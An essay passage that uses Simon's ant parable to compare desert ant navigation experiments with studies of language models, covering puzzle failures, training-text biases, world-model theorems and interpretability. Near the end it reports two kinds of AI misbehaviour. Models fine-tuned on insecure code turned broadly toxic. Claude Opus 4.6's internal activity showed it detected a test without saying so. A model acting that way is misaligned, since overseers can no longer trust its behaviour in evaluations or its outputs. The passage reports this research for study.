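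Biologists have tested what ants remember, most thoroughly in the desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis*. It lives on Tunisian salt pans, where it searches alone for dead insects and other arthropods. *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, published in June 2026, explains that heat and evenly scattered food make scent trails unsuitable there, so this ant has no trails like those on Hutchins's beach. It can travel as far as 1,200 meters, then head more or less directly for the nest. Martin Müller and Rüdiger Wehner (1988) recorded one ant that wandered 592 meters looking for food and returned by a 140-meter path.

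The ant does this by path integration, keeping a running total of its movements. Suppose it walks 30 meters east and then 40 meters north. The nest is then 50 meters away, about 37 degrees west of south. The ant doesn't need to remember the two legs if it updates that distance and direction as it goes. *Ant Navigation* describes the standard test, which is to catch an ant on its way home and release it somewhere distant and unfamiliar. If the ant then walks in the direction that would have led home from where it was caught, it must be using a stored total, because nothing at the new place indicates that direction.

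Müller and Wehner also made ants walk outward along a path with a bend and measured the direction they then headed to get home. The ants made small errors, consistently toward the inside of the bend. Adding the two segments of the path exactly wouldn't produce such errors, so Müller and Wehner concluded that the ant uses a simpler approximation.

To add up its movements, an ant must know their directions and distances. It gets directions from the sun and the pattern of polarized light in the sky. Researchers long did not know how it measures distance. One possibility was that it uses the energy it spends walking, but as *Walking on inclines* notes, ants carrying food home judge the distance as well as ants carrying nothing. Matthias Wittlinger, Wehner and Harald Wolf (2006) tested whether the ant in effect counts steps. They let ants walk 10 meters from the nest to a feeder, then lengthened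 some ants' legs with stilts made of pig bristles and cut other ants' legs to stumps. In a separate channel, they measured how far each group walked before starting to look for the nest.

| Legs on the way home | Distance walked before searching |
|---|---|
| Normal | 10.2 m |
| Stilts | 15.3 m |
| Stumps | 5.75 m |

This is what we would expect if the ants count steps, since the same number of steps covers more ground on stilts and less on stumps. Once the ants had returned to the nest and also made the outward trip on their altered legs, both groups searched at about the right distance.

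David Andel and Wehner (2004) exposed the running total without altering the ant. In *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis*, they made ants that had already reached the nest repeat the familiar route from the feeder. Suppose the route is 10 meters long. When the ant first arrives, its total is zero. If someone carries it back to the feeder and it follows the landmarks home again, the total will put it 10 meters beyond the nest, because the total doesn't include the distance it was carried. If the ant then relies on the total, it should turn around and run away from home, the behavior that gave the paper its subtitle.

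### How much does the ant remember?

The running total takes very little memory. By a rough calculation, storing a direction to the nearest degree and a distance of up to 1,200 meters to the nearest meter takes about 19 bits. The length of the outward path can't be worked out from the total, so Vera and Simon's ant, which forgets whether its last path was long or short, could still keep one. Their chimpanzee test is weaker, because a direct run home after a roundabout trip needs only a distance and a direction, and so isn't enough to show that a chimpanzee knows anything more about its surroundings.

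Other experiments show that ants also remember details of earlier trips. Collett, Collett and Wehner, in *Calibration of vector navigation in desert ants*, report that ants can return to a food site by recalling the total from their last visit and comparing it with the current one. Where there are landmarks, individual ants learn their own routes. Antoine Wystrach and colleagues (2020) dug a pit trap across such a route. Ants that had fallen in learned to skirt it within a few trips, apparently by linking the views just before the fall with what followed. Neither Simon's ant, which is easy to trap in a deep detour, nor Allen has this ability.

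*The Guidance of Desert Ants by Extended Landmarks* compares ants caught at a feeder, when their running total of distance and direction still pointed home, with ants caught near the nest, when it was close to zero. Both groups were released where visual landmarks and the sky compass indicated different directions home, and they resolved the conflict differently. Since the environment was the same for both groups, the difference had to come from inside the ants.

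These results don't mean that ants carry a map, and much of what guides them is as simple as Simon would have hoped. When the running total brings an ant near the nest but not to it, the ant walks in widening loops that keep returning to the starting point. *A simple mathematical model using centred loops and random perturbations accurately reconstructs* these search patterns, as its title says. But this winding path doesn't fit the parable well, because a flat salt pan has hardly any obstacles. The loops come from the ant's own rule, and the irregularities come from chance.

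The evidence against the hypothesis of simplicity comes from the number of mechanisms and how they interact. Besides using the sky compass and the step counter, *Cataglyphis* also measures distance from the flow of the ground beneath its eyes. *Two distance memories in desert ants* treats the two ways of measuring distance as separately evolved systems, each with its own memory. When the running total and the view indicate different directions home, ants often take a direction in between. They search more widely after longer trips, when the total is less reliable. For the last stretch, they follow carbon dioxide drifting from the nest. Simon could count learned routes as part of the environment, as he did with human memory, but hardly the compass, the counters and the rules for combining them, because these are built into the ant. A list of them is already much longer than "try climbing it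 obliquely" and "try detouring".

This counts against Vera and Simon's description of the ant, and against the idea that insects get by on reflexes alone. It doesn't decisively refute Simon, because he never said how simple "quite simple" was, and an ant specialized for the desert may have abilities that an ant on a beach lacks.

The caution still holds, because none of these biologists inferred a complex mechanism from a complex path. They moved the ants, changed their legs or reset their totals, and observed what happened. The straight path home was the simplest and the most revealing. An ant can walk it only because it has kept track of every turn on the way out, even though a straight path seems to need less explanation than a crooked one.

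## AI systems: present surroundings, training and inner structure

While a desert ant's running total covers a single trip, a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, carries the effects of training on a large share of the text on the Internet. One way to apply Simon's parable is to treat the model as the ant and the training text as the beach. During training, the model predicts the next word of a passage, compares its prediction with the actual word, and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the right word more likely next time. Repeating this simple step over an enormously complicated body of text produces an enormously complicated result. The people who wrote the text were also ants in Simon's sense, so the model's beach was itself made by other ants responding to their own surroundings.

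This is a fair picture of training, but the simple part is the training procedure, and people use the model it produces. That model then responds to a second environment, its present one, which consists of its prompt, tools and task. Its training environment is the data, tasks and rewards that shaped it, and its weights carry the results into every later use.

The earlier bound on description length therefore applies twice, with random choices again counting as part of a description:

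K(model) ≤ K(training procedure) + K(training environment) + c

K(answer) ≤ K(model) + K(present environment) + c

Suppose someone types "List the capital of every country" into a language model. The request takes up less than 300 bits, and the correct answer contains nearly 200 names. If the model has no search tool, most of the information in the answer has to come from the weights, and before that from the training text.

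Whether such a model is simple depends on where one draws its boundary. Simon counted a person's memory as part of the environment, and on the same principle the weights would be environment too. The model would then consist of only the network's layout and the training procedure, which programmers wrote and which are short compared with the weights. Most AI researchers count the weights as part of the system, and they have a good practical reason. A company can copy the weights and run them where the training text is absent, and anyone predicting what the model will do there needs to know what the weights contain. Much of the disagreement about whether an AI system's behavior comes from its environment or from inside it is about where to draw this boundary. Researchers can still make progress through experiments in which they change the present environment but keep the weights fixed, or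 change the training and then ask the same questions.

### The Tower of Hanoi with the pegs in view

In 2025, Shojaee and colleagues reported that language models' success on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi collapsed once the puzzles passed a certain size. Critics blamed the test, which required a model to write out its whole solution at once. This took a lot of text, and the model had to keep track of the disks itself.

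Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, connected two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, to an interface that tracked the disks for them and let them move one disk at a time. The interface blocked illegal moves and showed the new position after each legal one, and the models could see all their earlier moves. Performance still collapsed on puzzles of up to eight disks, and it did so at smaller sizes than when the same models wrote out the whole solution in one pass.

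That result is worse than it may seem, because the interface lets a model recover from a wrong move. Eight disks take at least 255 moves, so a model that gets each move right 99% of the time has only about an 8% chance of writing out a perfect solution. But a wrong move made through the interface takes the puzzle at most one move further from the goal, so it adds at most two moves. The solver in the last section that looks at the pegs again after every move could have used this interface to solve a puzzle of any size.

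The models instead kept returning to positions they had already visited. With eight disks, they repeated an earlier continuation about 40% of the time. Su and colleagues also found that as the puzzles grew, the models' choices became less like those of a perfect player and less like those of a player moving at random. The models were evidently following habits that worked badly on large puzzles.

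Su and colleagues conclude that apparent reasoning is largely a by-product of following high-probability patterns. They tested only one puzzle and two models, with a single run in each condition, which is limited evidence for so broad a claim. The versions of these models trained specifically for reasoning took only the one-pass test. Newer models have since overtaken both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, so the results don't establish how a current model would do. They do show that a system can fail to follow a simple rule even when its environment displays everything needed to apply it.

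### When worse information helps

An unhelpful environment can also make a system look better than it is. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) found a case of this with a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four movable parts. Whether one part can move depends on the positions of the others, and the solver has to discover these dependencies by trying moves. OpenAI's o1 model chose which part to move, a robot arm made the move, and the model had 20 steps to free the target part.

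The model received either camera images, images with depth added, or an exact written description of every part's position. It succeeded in 80% of trials with each, but reached that rate within 11 steps using plain images and 15 using the exact description. This was despite misreading the result of its move about 22% of the time with images and only 5% of the time with the description. A simple trial-and-error strategy modeled on how people solve such puzzles reached 80% in 9 steps and eventually solved every trial.

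With only ten trials per condition, the gap between 11 and 15 steps could be due to chance. Zenkri and Brock therefore ran a larger test in simulation with a different model, GPT-4o. They sometimes reported to the model the opposite of what its last move had done. The model succeeded 23% of the time when the reports were accurate, and almost three times as often when 40% of them were false.

The improvement is more likely to have come from false reports breaking up loops than from better inference from the reports. A single report that is wrong 40% of the time carries only about 3% as much information as a reliable one, if both outcomes are equally likely. When a part won't move, an accurate report shows the model the same position as before, and the model tends to try the same sequence again. Repeated sequences were less common at the noise levels where success was higher. This is a correlation,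 and Zenkri and Brock call the loops only a candidate mechanism. They also note that neither model is still state of the art.

Still, the simulation is a good reason not to attribute an agent's success or failure to its reasoning alone. The weights and the puzzle stayed the same while the success rate nearly tripled, so the change in the reports must have caused the increase. But false reports would not have helped a solver that had no tendency to loop, so the increase depended on both the reports and that tendency.

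### Habits from the training text

Simon thought one could often predict a well-adapted system's behavior from its goal and its surroundings. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) applied the same kind of reasoning to language models. The goal was to predict the next word and the surroundings were Internet text, so the researchers predicted that a model would do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

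A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". The decoding method is the same whatever the message says, but in one test OpenAI's GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

The frequency of the task mattered too. GPT-4 did well with a shift of 13 and poorly with a shift of 12. The two are equally hard, but the first is over 100 times more common in Internet text because people use it to hide spoilers and jokes. GPT-4 could also multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but struggled with a similar formula that has no special use.

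These experiments are like moving the pebbles on Simon's beach. A model that relied only on the cipher's rule would decode the new message whatever it said, but GPT-4 was partly reproducing patterns that were common in its training text. McCoy and colleagues claimed that some cases are harder than others and that the training environment predicts which. They didn't claim that models were incapable of these tasks. They used the most basic prompts and said that other prompting methods could raise accuracy a good deal.

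OpenAI trained o1 to work through problems in steps before answering, which made it a natural test of whether this weakness would last. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1 did much better but still had the same weakness.

| Model and task | Accuracy, unlikely answer | Accuracy, likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reversing a list of words | 53% | 97% |
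| GPT-4, decoding a shift cipher | 13% | 51% |
| o1, decoding a shift cipher | 47% | 92% |

In the first tests, o1 had no apparent trouble with rare versions of tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters, but it produced far more text in working out the answer. When the researchers made sorting harder by starting every word with the same letter, o1 was better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. They attribute the improvement to training on reasoning and the remaining weakness to next-word prediction. This explanation is plausible, but because it allows for both pressures, it would have fit almost any mixture of gains and failures. It predicts which cases will be harder but gives little indication of how much harder.

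A more recent experiment comes close to putting a model on a bare beach. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, asked three small models, from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 families, which shift had produced a string of letters. The strings were random, so there was no message to recover and no reason to prefer any of the 26 shifts. The researchers describe a model's score for each shift as a sum:

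score = standing preference + evidence in the prompt + noise

Random strings support every shift equally, so combining the scores from many strings reveals a model's standing preference. Each model clearly favored some shifts, and the pattern differed between models. The strings couldn't account for these preferences, so they had to come from the models. The experiment doesn't trace them to any particular training text. Cheng and colleagues treat the inferred preference as a summary of behavior and don't assume that the network stores it.

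### Insecure code and misbehavior elsewhere

Changing the training shows more directly what the training environment contributes. In a 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models that already behaved acceptably by training them further on a narrow set of answers containing code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general prompts. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment, and it was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a Chinese model for programming.

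They also trained models on two other sets of examples, and neither produced the effect. One set contained secure code, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the effect. The other contained insecure code that the user had asked for as teaching material, so the security holes are not enough either. The effect came from combining insecure code with a setting in which the user did not want it.

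Someone who stresses the environment can cite that last comparison. When the researchers changed the circumstances around the code, the model's general conduct changed too. Predicting the model's behavior required knowing what its training examples looked like as a whole.

Someone who stresses inner structure can point to how far the effect spread. If the model had stored what it learned like the ant that carries a list of steps at which to turn, it would have learned to write insecure code and otherwise stayed the same. The fine-tuning examples set off the wider change, but they don't connect insecure code with other subjects, so something in the network must have connected them before the fine-tuning began.

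Both are right about the part they describe. The connection presumably came from earlier training on human writing, so the first person can attribute it to the environment. The second can reply that it was already in the weights when Betley and colleagues began. They then agree about what happened and disagree only about whether to count learned structure as part of the system. The experiment does rule out a simpler view, that a model is a collection of separate responses, each copied from a different part of the training data.

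### What a general agent must contain

Some inner structure may be unavoidable. Brooks built robots without a model of the world, but Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that this approach has a limit. They define a world model as an estimate of how likely each action is to move the environment from one state to another.

Their theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and at least two possible actions. The odds never change, and the agent can see the full state. The agent receives goals made of up to n steps in sequence, including goals of the form "do this or that". For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If n is greater than 1, anyone who can observe what the agent would do for each goal can estimate every probability P in the environment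 with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an event has a probability of 0.5 and the agent does at least 90% as well as possible, the error is at most 0.24 when n is 11 and 0.075 when n is 101. An agent that can handle longer tasks must therefore contain a more accurate model.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes. The agent can aim for either "at most k openings in 10 pushes" or "more than k", and its first move shows which it has chosen. A perfect agent chooses "more than k" when k is 6, because that has a 65% chance, and switches to "at most k" when k is 7. An observer can infer from this switch that the door opens roughly 70% of the time, without looking inside the agent. An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly different point, so the error depends on δ.

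The same short program can extract the world model from every agent that meets the conditions, so the agent's description can't be much shorter than the model's. If the workings of an environment take a million bits to describe, no agent that is general in this sense can be described in a thousand. The hypothesis of simplicity can therefore hold for such an agent only if its world follows simple rules, as the Tower of Hanoi does, or if what the agent has learned counts as part of the environment.

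The theorem does not apply to Simon's ant. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model, and Simon's ant, which cannot see far ahead, is nearly such an agent. The theorem requires success across a range of goals, so it also does not apply to an animal or machine with only one goal. It does not apply to the models that went in circles on the Tower of Hanoi either, at least for that puzzle.

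Real environments rarely meet the theorem's conditions. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers recovered a fairly accurate model even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

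The theorem also doesn't establish how the agent works. It proves that the agent's choices contain the information, but Richens and colleagues say this doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. Finding out whether it does requires examining the agent's internal structure.

### Looking inside

Researchers can inspect every weight in a neural network and record all its internal activity, which no biologist can do with an ant. Yet some of them now give less priority to a complete account of how a model works. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic studies what happens inside neural networks. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team long aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of models by breaking them into components, but now focuses mostly on work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic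 Vision for Interpretability* described a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering by Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

That change is weak evidence of how complicated models are inside, because Lindsey attributes it mainly to the needs of current safety work. For example, newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's output may miss more of what it is doing.

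In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, and that networks may be far easier to understand than they once seemed. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, about 90% of cases involved one main job, and only 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata presents this view as a working hypothesis. Even if it is correct, a system of understandable parts can be very complicated, just as a city directory is easy to read line by line but can't be shortened to a few rules.

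The estimate may also depend on the text the network was given. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), LessWrong user testingthewaters asks whether the explanations would still hold for gibberish, newly invented patterns, and prompts designed to make a model misbehave. Simon similarly wanted his account of the ant to hold on other beaches.

Partial accounts can already be useful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe part of the model's internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is good, the description must contain much of the information. The training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked important findings by other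 methods. When they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which its internal activity indicated that it was in a test, although it didn't write this. A model that behaves well because it has detected a test can produce the same transcript as one that would behave well anyway.
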